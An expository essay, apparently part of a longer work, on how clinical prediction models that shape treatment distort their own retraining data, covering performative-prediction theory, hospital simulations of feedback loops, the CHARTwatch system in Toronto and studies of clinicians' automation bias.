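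Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of their assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. They then simulated a bank using records of 18,357 loan applicants. The simulated applicants could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to improve their scores under the current model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change and failed to settle when they were easy to change. Only the least responsive applicants they simulated met the theorem's condition, so retraining can also settle when the condition is not met.

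A stable model doesn't necessarily have the smallest possible error, because a different model would have produced different data. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose, for example, that the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which the predicted chance exceeds 50%. The stable prediction is 62.5%, and heads then comes up 62.5% of the time. But a prediction of 66.7% has a slightly smaller squared error, even though heads comes up only 63.3% of the time, because the higher prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the smallest error "performatively optimal", a term that refers to its accuracy, not to whether anyone is better off.

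### A rule for strong influence

The convergence condition requires the model's influence on the data to be small. Once a protocol ties treatment to a flag, that may no longer be true. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when the influence is large. The starting assumption is that part of the outcome, the stable signal, doesn't depend on the model. Retraining then follows a simple rule:

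next prediction = (α × stable signal + β × current prediction) ÷ (1 + δ)

Here α is the weight of the stable signal in the new labels, and β is the weight of the current prediction. If β is positive, predictions pull outcomes towards themselves, and if it is negative, they push outcomes away. During training, developers can also add δ, a penalty on large predictions. They usually use this technique, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data.

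Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by β ÷ (1 + δ), so the predictions converge exactly when β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. If β is 1.5, the distance grows by half in each round without a penalty, but shrinks by a quarter with δ = 1. Developers can therefore make the predictions converge however strong their influence is, by setting the regularization penalty high enough.

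With the penalty, the predictions settle at α ÷ (1 + δ − β) times the stable signal. The penalty changes this multiple, so the predicted risks may all be too low or too high. If α and β are the same for every patient, the patients are still ranked correctly, and Hardt concludes that retraining preserves rankings but not absolute numbers. A correct ranking is enough for a website that only has to decide which video to show first, but a hospital that treats everyone above 10% also needs the number to be right.

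The next three cases are invented to illustrate this rule and do not come from Hardt's paper. Each follows a group of patients whom the model cannot tell apart. The model's prediction for them is f, clinicians' reliance on it is r, and there is no penalty, so δ is 0. Developers train each new model only on the latest records.

### When labels copy the model

Suppose the label is a clinician's judgement. For a share r of patients, the clinician adopts the model's answer, and for the rest she records the truth. The average label is then

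(1 − r) × truth + r × f

so α is 1 − r and β is r. As long as r is below 1, the predictions settle on the truth. Reliance determines how long this takes, because each retraining leaves a share r of the previous error. At r = 0.5, only 3% of the original error remains after five rounds. At r = 0.95, 77% does.

Hardt uses the same mathematics to reach the optimistic conclusion that repeated retraining will eventually settle on an item's quality, even if a click is 90% due to the item's position on the page and 10% due to its quality. In the clinical case, with an r of 0.9, removing nine-tenths of the error takes 22 retrainings, which is 22 years for the invented hospital because it retrains once a year.

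Reliance preserves the model's error and also makes it look smaller. Suppose the true risk is 10% and the model predicts 20%. At r = 0.5 the labels average 15%, so the model seems to be off by five percentage points. At r = 0.95 they average 19.5%, so it seems to be off by half a point. A committee that sees the gap shrink may conclude that the model has improved and give the system more authority, which would raise r again.

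If r keeps rising, the error may never disappear. Suppose r is 1 − 1/(t + 1)² in round t, which gives 0.75, 0.89, 0.94 and 0.96 in the first four rounds. The share of the error that remains is the product of these values, which approaches one half as the rounds continue, so half of the first model's error is never corrected even though some clinicians record the truth in every round. If r rises more slowly, as 1 − 1/(t + 1), the error shrinks toward zero, with a sixth of it left after five rounds.

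Hardt proves the general condition for language models trained partly on text from earlier models. Unless some round uses only real data, the error disappears if and only if the sum of the shares of real data over all rounds grows without limit. In the faster case above, the independent shares are ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which never add up to more than about 0.64, while the sum of the shares in the slower case, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, grows without limit. The error can therefore still disappear if independent checking becomes a smaller part of the data over time, provided its share does not shrink too fast.

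This case assumes that clinicians who ignore the model record the truth. If they share a bias, retraining will settle on a signal that includes it. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, 2024) models this situation, in which later models learn from human decisions that are only a proxy for the truth. The process can converge to different stable points, where the model performs as well as the people who use it. In an experiment on a task with known right answers, people improved on the model's predictions at many levels of model performance. They would have improved on them more if they had followed the recommendations rationally, and paying them for better decisions made no detectable difference.

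### When a prediction leads clinicians to withhold treatment

In the second case, the label is death, which nobody can copy from a screen. With treatment, 10% of the patients die. Clinicians withhold treatment with probability r × f, and every untreated patient dies. This is a smooth version of the ECMO rule. The death rate is

10% + 90% × r × f

so β is 0.9 × r. The first model, trained on records from before deployment, correctly predicts 10%. Retraining then changes its prediction as follows.

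| Reliance r | First prediction | After five retrainings | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 38% | 53% |
| 1 | 10% | 47% | 100% |

At each of the final values, the model is perfectly calibrated. Of 100 patients at r = 0.9, clinicians withhold treatment from 47, who all die, and about 5 of the 53 treated patients also die. The model predicts a death rate of 53%, which matches the rate the hospital observes, allowing for rounding. At r = 1, the model predicts that everyone will die, so clinicians treat nobody and all the patients die.

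The hospital could see the harm by comparing the new death rate with the 10% from before deployment, if nothing else had changed. The first model would also look badly calibrated in its first year of use at r = 0.9, when it predicts that 10% of patients will die and 18% do. If the hospital locked the model there, the death rate would stay at 18%, but retraining in response to the poor calibration raises it to 53%.

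Such cases are possible under very general conditions. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that developers can always find predictions that stay calibrated in use, however the predictions affect outcomes. The calibration can hold within many subgroups of patients as well as overall. Outcomes then look as if they had been drawn from the model's forecasts, so anyone who examined the data might conclude that the model had no influence. But Perdomo also constructs a case in which such predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes and have nearly the largest possible error.

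Minimizing squared error would not protect the patients either. At r = 0.9, the smallest error comes from predicting 100%, when 91 in 100 patients die and the prediction is correct for all of them. A stable prediction of 53% has close to the largest possible error, since about half the patients die and the prediction does not distinguish them from the survivors. Predicting 0% saves the most lives because clinicians then treat everyone, but it is wrong for the 10 in 100 who die anyway. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* makes the same point more generally, that the score that leads to the fewest bad outcomes is not necessarily the one that predicts them accurately.

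### When treatment prevents the outcome

In the third case, high predictions lead to treatment that works. Without treatment, 60% of the patients fall ill. Clinicians treat with probability r × f, and treatment prevents some share of the cases. If r times that share is 0.5, the recorded rate of illness is

60% − 30% × f

so β is −0.3. The first model predicts 60%, and in its first year of use 42% fall ill. The second model predicts 42%, so clinicians treat fewer patients and 47% fall ill. The predictions continue to overshoot by less and less until they settle at 46%.

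The patients are better off than they were without the model, but retraining has lost part of the benefit. A locked model would have kept predicting 60% while the rate of illness stayed at 42%, so it would have looked miscalibrated every year. A monitoring programme that requires good calibration would therefore replace it with a model that leaves 4 more patients in 100 ill.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* gives two examples of how this misleads people. Suppose a score shows that a drug increases the risk of an emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. If developers then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions, it will underestimate the drug's danger. Similarly, a successful influenza vaccination campaign makes influenza look like a small risk, which could suggest that vaccination is no longer necessary.

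The paper also proves that this kind of retraining doesn't always settle. If a higher predicted risk always leads to a larger intervention, there is exactly one stable point, but the predictions end up swinging between two values when the response to the score is too steep there. A protocol with a treatment threshold can make the response as steep as possible. Suppose patients have a 60% risk without treatment, treatment halves it, and clinicians treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%. The first model predicts 60%, everyone gets treatment, and 30% fall ill. The next model predicts 30%, nobody gets treatment, and 60% fall ill. Each model exactly matches the records it learned from but is wrong by 30 percentage points about the patients it is used on.

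### What developers can learn from successive models

Because Hardt's rule is so simple, the developers could calculate β from three consecutive models, without waiting for the predictions to settle. β is (1 + δ) times the ratio of the second change in the prediction to the first. In the withheld-treatment case with r = 0.5, the first three predictions are 10%, 14.5% and 16.525%. The changes are 4.5 and 2.025 points, so β is 0.45. Subtracting the model's influence from the second prediction gives 14.5 − 0.45 × 10 = 10%, the true risk with treatment.

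But this calculation doesn't show how the model influences the labels. Suppose successive models predict 20%, 15% and 12.5%, approaching 10%. If half of the labels copy the model, the true risk is 10% and retraining is correcting an error. The same sequence appears if the risk would be 5% without the model's influence and clinicians withhold a fully effective treatment with r at about 0.53. In that case, the predictions are approaching 10% because use of the model has doubled the risk. If the label is death, the hospital can rule out copying. With a label such as a sepsis diagnosis, it may not know whether the system changed who fell ill or only whom clinicians diagnosed. The predictions and labels alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so someone has to find out how the labels were produced.

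### Thresholds, small groups and changing reliance

The three cases assume that labels respond linearly to predictions. Hardt shows that some curved responses lead to the same rule. For example, the rule applies to the log-odds of the outcome if they respond linearly and developers train the model with the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. If patients respond differently from one another, even the ranking may fail. Suppose some patients have a true risk of 10% and an r of 0.9, while others have a true risk of 30% and an r of 0.1. In the withheld-treatment case, the first group settles at 53% and the second at 32%, so the model ranks the patients with the lower true risk as higher risk.

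Thresholds are a more serious problem, because a tiny change in a prediction can reverse the decision. Perdomo notes that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed threshold, which violates the smoothness assumption in the 2020 theorem. Perdomo's own method works despite such jumps, but it chooses at random among the models from earlier rounds. Two identical patients could then receive different risk estimates by chance, which a hospital might find hard to defend.

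A threshold combined with limited data can make a chance error permanent. Suppose the hospital withholds treatment whenever predicted mortality exceeds 15%, and withholding is again fatal. For patients with a true risk of 10%, both 10% and 100% are stable points. With unlimited data, the model would stay at 10%. But if there are only 50 such patients a year, 8 or more of them will die in about one year in eight, even though all are treated. If the model predicts last year's death rate, its prediction then exceeds the threshold, the hospital stops treating these patients, and the prediction rises to 100% and stays there. Over ten yearly retrainings, the chance of this is nearly three in four. With 500 patients a year, it is less than one in a thousand at each retraining, so the risk is greatest for rare conditions.

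Perdomo and colleagues prove that with enough records, retraining ends up close to the stable point, provided the model's influence is at most half of what their main theorem allows. To halve the remaining distance, their guarantee requires the number of records to double once for each variable in the data. With ten measurements and one outcome, that means 2,048 times as many records. This is a worst case, and real models may need far fewer. For a model that changes after every patient, Hardt shows that the average error vanishes if the changes shrink over time at a suitable rate. If the changes stay the same size, some random error can remain.

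Developers can also combine new records with old ones, which makes the model more stable, but its errors shrink more slowly. Hardt works this out for text, and the same formula applies to copied labels. If the invented vendor keeps its original five years of records and adds one year at a time, 72% of the first model's error remains after five retrainings at r = 0.5, compared with 3% if it uses only the latest year. Most of the delay comes from the old records, since half of the first model's error would remain even if no clinician copied the model.

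The assumption of constant reliance fits the argument about authority least. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the standard theory, people react to each model as if it were the first. Clinicians who have worked with three versions of a sepsis flag will draw on that experience when they use the fourth. Some extensions let people adapt gradually, and Hardt also allows influence to vary. If the influence stays far enough below the limit for convergence, the starting model eventually stops affecting the predictions. If the influence also settles at a fixed value, that value determines where the predictions end up. In the withheld-treatment case, a rise in reliance from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore moves the end point from 18% to 53%, however carefully the hospital began.

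Changing reliance also makes the calculated β wrong. If r rises from 0.5 to 0.9 between the first two retrainings, the predictions are 10%, 14.5% and 21.7%, and the formula gives a β of 1.61 and a true risk of minus 1.6%. The developers would notice this error because a risk can't be negative, but a smaller rise in reliance would give a wrong answer that looked plausible.

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that captures the whole relationship between models and the data they produce in a real setting. To collect one, a hospital would have to deploy many different models and record how each affected patients, which could be very expensive or unethical. Researchers therefore run experiments on artificial data or on real records to which they have added an assumed response to the model.

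## Whether retraining on a system's own results improves it

The argument's second premise is that retraining improves a system or makes it look better. Most tests of this premise use old hospital records. Researchers retrain a model year by year, as a hospital would, and compare it with a model they leave unchanged. The retrained model usually performs better if they assume nobody acted on the predictions, but it can perform much worse if they assume clinicians did.

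### The case for updating

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) concerns a model that predicts at emergency triage whether a patient will need admission. The researchers trained it on records from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on the next six years. Its mean AUC was 0.875 without updates and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months brought no further gain. The unchanged model still ranked patients well, but its forecasts of hospital bed demand got much worse, with an average daily error of 0.04 beds on the training data and 7.4 beds afterwards.

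A model predicting admissions from a children's emergency department was also less well calibrated without retraining. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies was 5.2 percentage points for the unchanged model and 3.1 with weekly retraining.

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared several ways of retraining. Their models predicted weeks of severe high blood sugar in 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, whose records they divided into six batches by date. A model they never updated had an average AUC of 0.59 to 0.62, depending on the analysis. Retraining on all earlier batches gave 0.64 to 0.65, but retraining on only the latest batch gave 0.60 to 0.61, about the same as never updating.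 Retraining on a sample drawn from all earlier batches, but only the size of one batch, did about as well as retraining on all their data. The benefit therefore seems to have come from records that covered a longer period, rather than from newer records or more of them.

An update that improves the average can still change the answer for a particular patient. Up to 7% of predictions flipped from one update to the next. Predictions were unstable for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, and for 5.4% of participants from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. Bilionis and colleagues write that retraining on only the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups, both in how often the model flagged them and in how often it caught their high-risk weeks. Their averages support this for age but not for sex, where this method had the smallest gaps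 of the four methods.

All these gains were measured on replayed records. In live systems, the evidence that models decay is clearer than the evidence that retraining repairs them. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a 2023 review, found that about two-thirds of post-installation studies did not report how well the model performed in use. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two a marked decline. Bilionis and colleagues add that few approved AI devices have any reported retraining after deployment.

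Apparent decay in a model may also come from changes in its labels. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) describes calibration shifts in models for delirium and sepsis. The labels for both conditions came from the codes that hospitals assign at discharge. The researchers suspect that coding practice changed, which would affect their kidney-injury model less because its labels came from laboratory values. If they are right, retraining would restore calibration by fitting the models to the new coding practice, but it would not make them better at finding sick patients.

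### When false alarms become recorded deaths

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, also replayed records, but simulated clinicians acting on the predictions. They used 31,269 intensive-care stays of more than 48 hours at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died, and the model predicted which ones would. Whenever it wrongly predicted death and the clinician trusted it, the simulation changed the patient's label from survival to death, as if the patient had received palliative care instead of treatment. No other prediction changed a label. Adam and colleagues reason that a patient wrongly predicted to survive will get treatment and die anyway.

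The first comparison used random forests, which combine many decision trees. One static model was trained once on the earliest records, while the others were retrained each year on all the data so far. The retrained models clearly outperformed the static one when there was no feedback, but performed worse than it when there was.

In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the years to keep the mix of patients the same, and updated a simpler model, a logistic regression, 50 times. After each update, they reset the threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% according to the records. They then tested the model on separate patients whose labels it could not affect. Its AUC stayed level while its false positive rate kept rising.

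Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die with normal treatment, and that the model flags 60 of them along with 180 of the 900 who would survive. Clinicians follow every flag, and all 240 flagged patients die as a result. The records now contain 280 deaths, 240 of which were flagged, and 720 survivors, none of whom were flagged. The model's measured detection rate has risen from 60% to 86%, and its measured false positive rate has fallen from 20% to zero.

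The developers want the model to flag 20% of survivors, so they lower the threshold until it flags 144 of the 720 recorded survivors. Among the next 1,000 patients, it flags 324 of the 900 who would have survived, or 36%. After another round, it flags 49%. This can happen even if the model ranks patients in the same order throughout, so that its true AUC never changes.

The model appears much better in the records, even though 180 patients have died unnecessarily. Adam and colleagues propose detecting these feedback loops by testing whether the measured detection rate rises significantly after deployment. A quality committee could easily take the same rise as proof that the model had improved.

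The method of updating also affected how quickly false positives rose. They rose fastest when each update was a small adjustment using only the latest batch. Complete retraining on only the past year's data was also among the worst methods, although earlier research on records from the same hospital had recommended it because it adapts quickly to change. The methods that kept the original training data did best, because its many correct labels diluted the false new ones.

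Adam and colleagues next varied how often clinicians trusted the model. When clinicians adopted its answer 50% to 90% of the time and otherwise used their own judgement, false positives rose much more slowly than when they always adopted it. The clinicians' own error rate made little difference. The researchers find this encouraging because a slower rise gives people more time to notice a problem.

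In a more realistic version, clinicians' trust equaled 1 minus the model's latest false positive rate, measured on the original training records, whose labels were still correct. With XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, this slowed the model's decline, because as its false positive rate rose, trust fell and fewer false alarms became labels.

With a random forest, the simulated clinicians' trust in the model rose even as false alarms among new patients kept increasing. To keep the false positive rate at 20% across all the accumulated records, the simulation had to raise the threshold rapidly. The model then flagged fewer of the original patients, so its measured error fell, and trust rose as a result. The clinicians checked the model against uncontaminated labels, but these belonged to old patients from whom the model had already learned, so they revealed little about how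 it performed on new ones.

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) looked for design choices that limit the damage. In most experiments, they assumed that every false alarm becomes a label. One design choice is the threshold, which developers often set to maximize the F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. On the intensive-care data, this gave an initial false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold with a rate of 9% produced a better model on average after the first few years, because fewer errors entered the records.

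The choice of model complexity can also affect how quickly performance deteriorates. At an initial false positive rate of 10%, simple and complex models deteriorated about equally. At 20%, neural networks with more layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because they were flexible enough to fit the false labels. Without feedback, the most complex network eventually became the better model. Standard techniques for limiting a network's flexibility prevented much of the deterioration caused by feedback.

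The frequency of updates mattered less than expected. Frequent small updates did more harm than occasional large ones only if developers discarded older records as new ones arrived, rather than keeping all the old data. Adam and colleagues also point out that a silent trial cannot reveal any of this, because clinicians don't see the predictions and so can't act on them.

### When correct alarms prevent recorded deaths

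Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, mainly studied how use can make a model less valid. In their simulations, a correct warning can lead clinicians to save the patient, so the record shows the warning signs of death followed by survival. They varied the share of correct warnings that avert the outcome, which they call the effective intervention rate, from 0 to 75%. They also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe came to harm because staff gave them less attention.

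The data came from about 130,000 intensive-care patients at the Boston hospital and the Mount Sinai system in New York. To test retraining, Vaid and colleagues divided the Boston records into ten periods. They trained a model to predict mortality on one period, changed labels in the next as if clinicians had used the model, retrained it, and repeated these steps for the remaining periods. After each retraining, they set the model's threshold to identify 90% of deaths.

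Even when only 5% of correct warnings averted a death, one round of retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. The false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model wrongly flags, rose from 56% to 73%. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds, which fits the theory of stable points, but it remained lower than before retraining.

These figures are from a preprint. The final article appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023 and, according to ACP Internist, found a loss of 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining. Gotkine (2023), in *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, confirms that the model still had to catch 90% of deaths. The percentages are evidently relative, since the fall from 0.44 to 0.27 in the preprint's main example is a loss of 39%, the largest in the published range.

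Vaid and colleagues also showed that one system can contaminate another's training data. In the New York records, they simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict death. Preventing a kidney injury can prevent a later death, and 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data came within 72 hours of such an injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of these deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. The published article reports losses of 8% to 15% in this scenario. Replacing a model therefore doesn't solve the problem if the new one learns from the same records.

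When clinicians used the two models at once, acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other model's prediction out of date. If clinicians acted on 75% of correct predictions, about a quarter of the kidney predictions became out of date.

### A working system in Toronto

CHARTwatch is an early-warning system that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced on its general medicine ward in 2020. It predicts which patients will die or need intensive care and sends two or three alerts a day. Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) report in *From compute to care* that its AUC was 0.79 during silent testing and 0.76 over the first 19 months of use. They worried that retraining would make the system worse, because its alerts are meant to prevent the outcomes it would learn from.

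To help the hospital decide whether to retrain, Colacci, Adam and colleagues used surveys and chart reviews to measure the effects of 100 consecutive alerts. (George-Alexandru Adam led the two earlier simulation studies.) They reported the results in a 2025 conference poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Agreement was associated with more clinical action.

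Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining under a range of assumptions. In the scenario closest to what they had observed, the system caught 70% of bad outcomes and its alerts averted 10% of those. The AUC fell by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses added up. If it fell by 1% each time, an AUC of 0.76 would be about 0.69 after ten retrainings.

The live AUC had also fallen by about 3% without any retraining. The model may have decayed by less than that, because successful alerts also lower the measured AUC. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) confirms this effect in simulations with a published hospital model. A hospital that retrained in response to the apparent drop would be training on the very records in which the alerts had worked.

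### Why the results differ

The simulations differ most obviously in how many labels they change. In Adam and colleagues' worst case, about 100 of the first 1,000 patients would have died, and a false positive rate of 20% adds 180 recorded deaths that did not happen. Vaid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that every false positive is recorded as a death. The Toronto survey supports them, since clinicians there disagreed with a third of the alerts.

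| Simulation | Deaths or other bad outcomes erased, per 100 | Added, per 100 | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues, 2020, full trust | 0 | 180 | False positives keep rising, while the AUC can stay level |
| Vaid and colleagues, lowest rate | 4.5 | about 4 | AUC falls by about 10% after one retraining, then levels off |
| Colacci and colleagues, closest to practice | 7 | 0 | AUC falls by less than 2% each time |

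The entries for Vaid and colleagues assume that 10% of patients die, as in Adam and colleagues' extract from the same hospital. Of every 1,000 patients, the model flags 90 of the 100 who would die, and 5% of these warnings, or 4.5, prevent a death. It also correctly predicts that 396 patients will survive, and neglect harms 1% of them, or about 4.

Vaid and colleagues found a larger loss than Colacci and colleagues despite erasing fewer averted outcomes, so the number erased cannot explain the difference. Neglect may partly explain it. The four added deaths all occur among patients whom the model rated as safe. To catch 90% of recorded deaths, developers must lower the threshold enough to include some of these patients, and they will then flag many healthy patients with similar scores.

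The kidney scenario supports the same conclusion. Neglect affected only patients whose kidney injury the model had missed, a much smaller group. Even after 185 of 1,074 deaths had disappeared, the new model's AUC was only 4% lower. But the two scenarios used different hospitals and training procedures. Vaid and colleagues also write that retraining does damage even without neglect, so neglect can't be the only cause.

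For the argument about authority, whether the model's records make it look better or worse matters more than how much performance it loses. If false alarms become recorded deaths, the model gets worse but looks better in its own records, which is consistent with the second premise. If correct alarms prevent deaths that would have been recorded, the model looks worse even before retraining, and retraining can then make it actually worse, so the premise fails.

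A real system can change labels in both directions. CHARTwatch's developers trained it to predict deaths and transfers to intensive or palliative care, and clinicians decide on the transfers. The hospital also emails the palliative care team a daily list of newly high-risk patients, so that the team can ask the patients' physicians whether a consultation would help. If some of these patients then move to palliative care, their records will confirm the prediction, even if the move was right for them and their health was no different. The Toronto simulation modelled only patients who survived because of an alert, so its loss of under 2% does not include this effect. Pou-Prom and colleagues do not report how often it occurred.

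### Removing affected patients before retraining

Developers could leave contaminated records out of the retraining data. In both of their studies, Adam and colleagues got the best results by dropping every patient whom the model had flagged. In the 2020 study, this performed nearly as well as an ideal method in which the false labels were known exactly. Dropping randomly chosen recorded deaths, just enough to return the death rate to its original level, worked nearly as well. But dropping flagged patients also raised the AUC when there was no feedback, so some of the benefit must have come from something other than removing contaminated records.

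In 2022, Adam and colleagues tested more selective methods, which look for mislabelled records by checking how each one affects the model's performance. These methods are good at finding random errors, but the false labels in a feedback loop are harder to find because they agree with what the model already predicts. On a set of credit records, none of the methods did better than chance.

Vaid and colleagues removed only patients for whom clinicians had acted on a prediction. This mostly restored one measure of accuracy after retraining, but not specificity. In the kidney scenario, removing these patients helped to varying degrees when few warnings had averted an outcome, and made no noticeable difference when many had. Vaid and colleagues also gave the model information about which patients had been affected, but it came to depend too heavily on this and did worse on new patients.

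Their method also requires a record of which predictions clinicians acted on. Without one, a hospital may have to exclude every flagged patient from the retraining data. In University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid calls on hospitals to start tracking the patients whose care is influenced by predictions. Even with a good record, it would be unclear whether some alerts changed what clinicians did, such as the 36 alerts in Toronto that clinicians had expected.

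Colacci and colleagues removed every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome, and found that this may reduce the damage. However, the method discards a lot of sound data. In CHARTwatch's first 19 months, about 26 in 100 alerted patients died or went to intensive care. If alerts averted 10% of such outcomes, about 3 of the other 74 owed their good outcome to the alert. Removing all 74 eliminates those 3 misleading labels, but it leaves new records in which every alerted patient has a bad outcome. A model trained on them would probably overestimate the risk for similar patients, and the AUC might not reveal the error.

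Dropping all flagged patients avoids that distortion but also removes most of the sepsis cases. In the invented hospital's first year, it would remove only 1,250 of 10,000 records, but these would include 300 of the 500 patients with sepsis. The other 200 are the ones the model missed, so to recognize typical sepsis, the new model would have to rely on the vendor's original five years of records, which get older with every update. Retraining would no longer correct for changes in the disease or its treatment among high-risk patients, although that was the reason for updating the model. The hospital would need new records of high-risk patients whose care the system had not influenced, which it could get only by keeping a hold-out group.

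## How clinicians come to rely on a system

The argument's third premise is that better measured results increase both clinicians' reliance on a system and its formal standing. The part about clinicians is true only if they notice how well a system performs and follow it more often when it performs well. Some of Adam and colleagues' simulated clinicians adjusted their trust to the model's measured error rate, but real clinicians rarely know that rate. If clinicians' reliance on a system stays high after its performance falls, the system will have more authority than the evidence supports.

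Greater reliance on a system is warranted when its advice is more likely to be right than the clinician's own judgement. Researchers call it automation bias when people accept wrong advice because it came from a machine, and algorithm aversion when they reject correct advice for the same reason. Loss of skill is a separate problem because it concerns how well clinicians perform without advice.

### Disagreements over retinal photographs

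Researchers can tell warranted reliance from automation bias only if they know the right answer, the clinician's first diagnosis and the final decision. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) recorded all three in *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice*. In their study, 33 ophthalmologists each diagnosed 154 retinal photographs, for 5,082 readings in all. For each photograph, they then saw the five diseases and five types of lesion that an AI model, ReVision, rated most likely, with a heat map of the suspicious areas, and made a final decision. When their first diagnosis conflicted with the model's top answer, trainees changed it 75.4% of the time and experts 42.6%.

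Most of the trainees' extra reliance on the model was warranted. They were right in 51.5% of readings on their own and 75.5% with the model's help. Every group, including the experts, scored between 72% and 76% with that help.

Across all participants, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.2%. Of the diagnoses they changed, 70.4% went from wrong to right and 6.3% from right to wrong. These figures imply about 1,170 changes, of which about 830 corrected an error and 70 introduced one. But in about 760 other readings, the ophthalmologist kept a wrong diagnosis despite a suggestion that could have corrected it. So rejecting good advice accounted for about ten times as many wrong diagnoses as accepting bad advice.

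Part of the reason is that the model gave more good advice than bad. The ophthalmologists could tell the two apart, but not very well. They gave up a correct diagnosis about one time in three when the model was wrong (70 of 210), and accepted the model's correction about half the time when they were wrong and it offered one.

Automation bias may be worse on a ward than in Guo and colleagues' study, because a nurse often sees the flag before forming an opinion, while their participants committed to their own judgement first. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, cite an experiment in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to a judgement before seeing it.

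### Wrong advice from a trusted source

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

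This shows that reliance can survive repeated errors within a session. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions, so it's unclear whether those suggestions caused the reliance. A comparison group that saw errors from the start might have been just as trusting.

Language models raise the same problem, since they can give wrong advice in fluent, confident prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations,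 according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with the planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the errors lowered performance only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice the average loss.

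These physicians were still susceptible to flawed advice despite their training. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice helped them a great deal, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

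Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for over-reliance in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Physicians can thus adjust how much they rely on a system when information about its accuracy comes with its advice. The traffic light depends on the other models' ratings, though, so it will fail when those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

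### Right advice that clinicians don't use

In a randomized trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, doctors with access to a language model did worse than the model alone, which suggests that clinicians do not simply follow whichever source performs best. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. Those with the model scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group.

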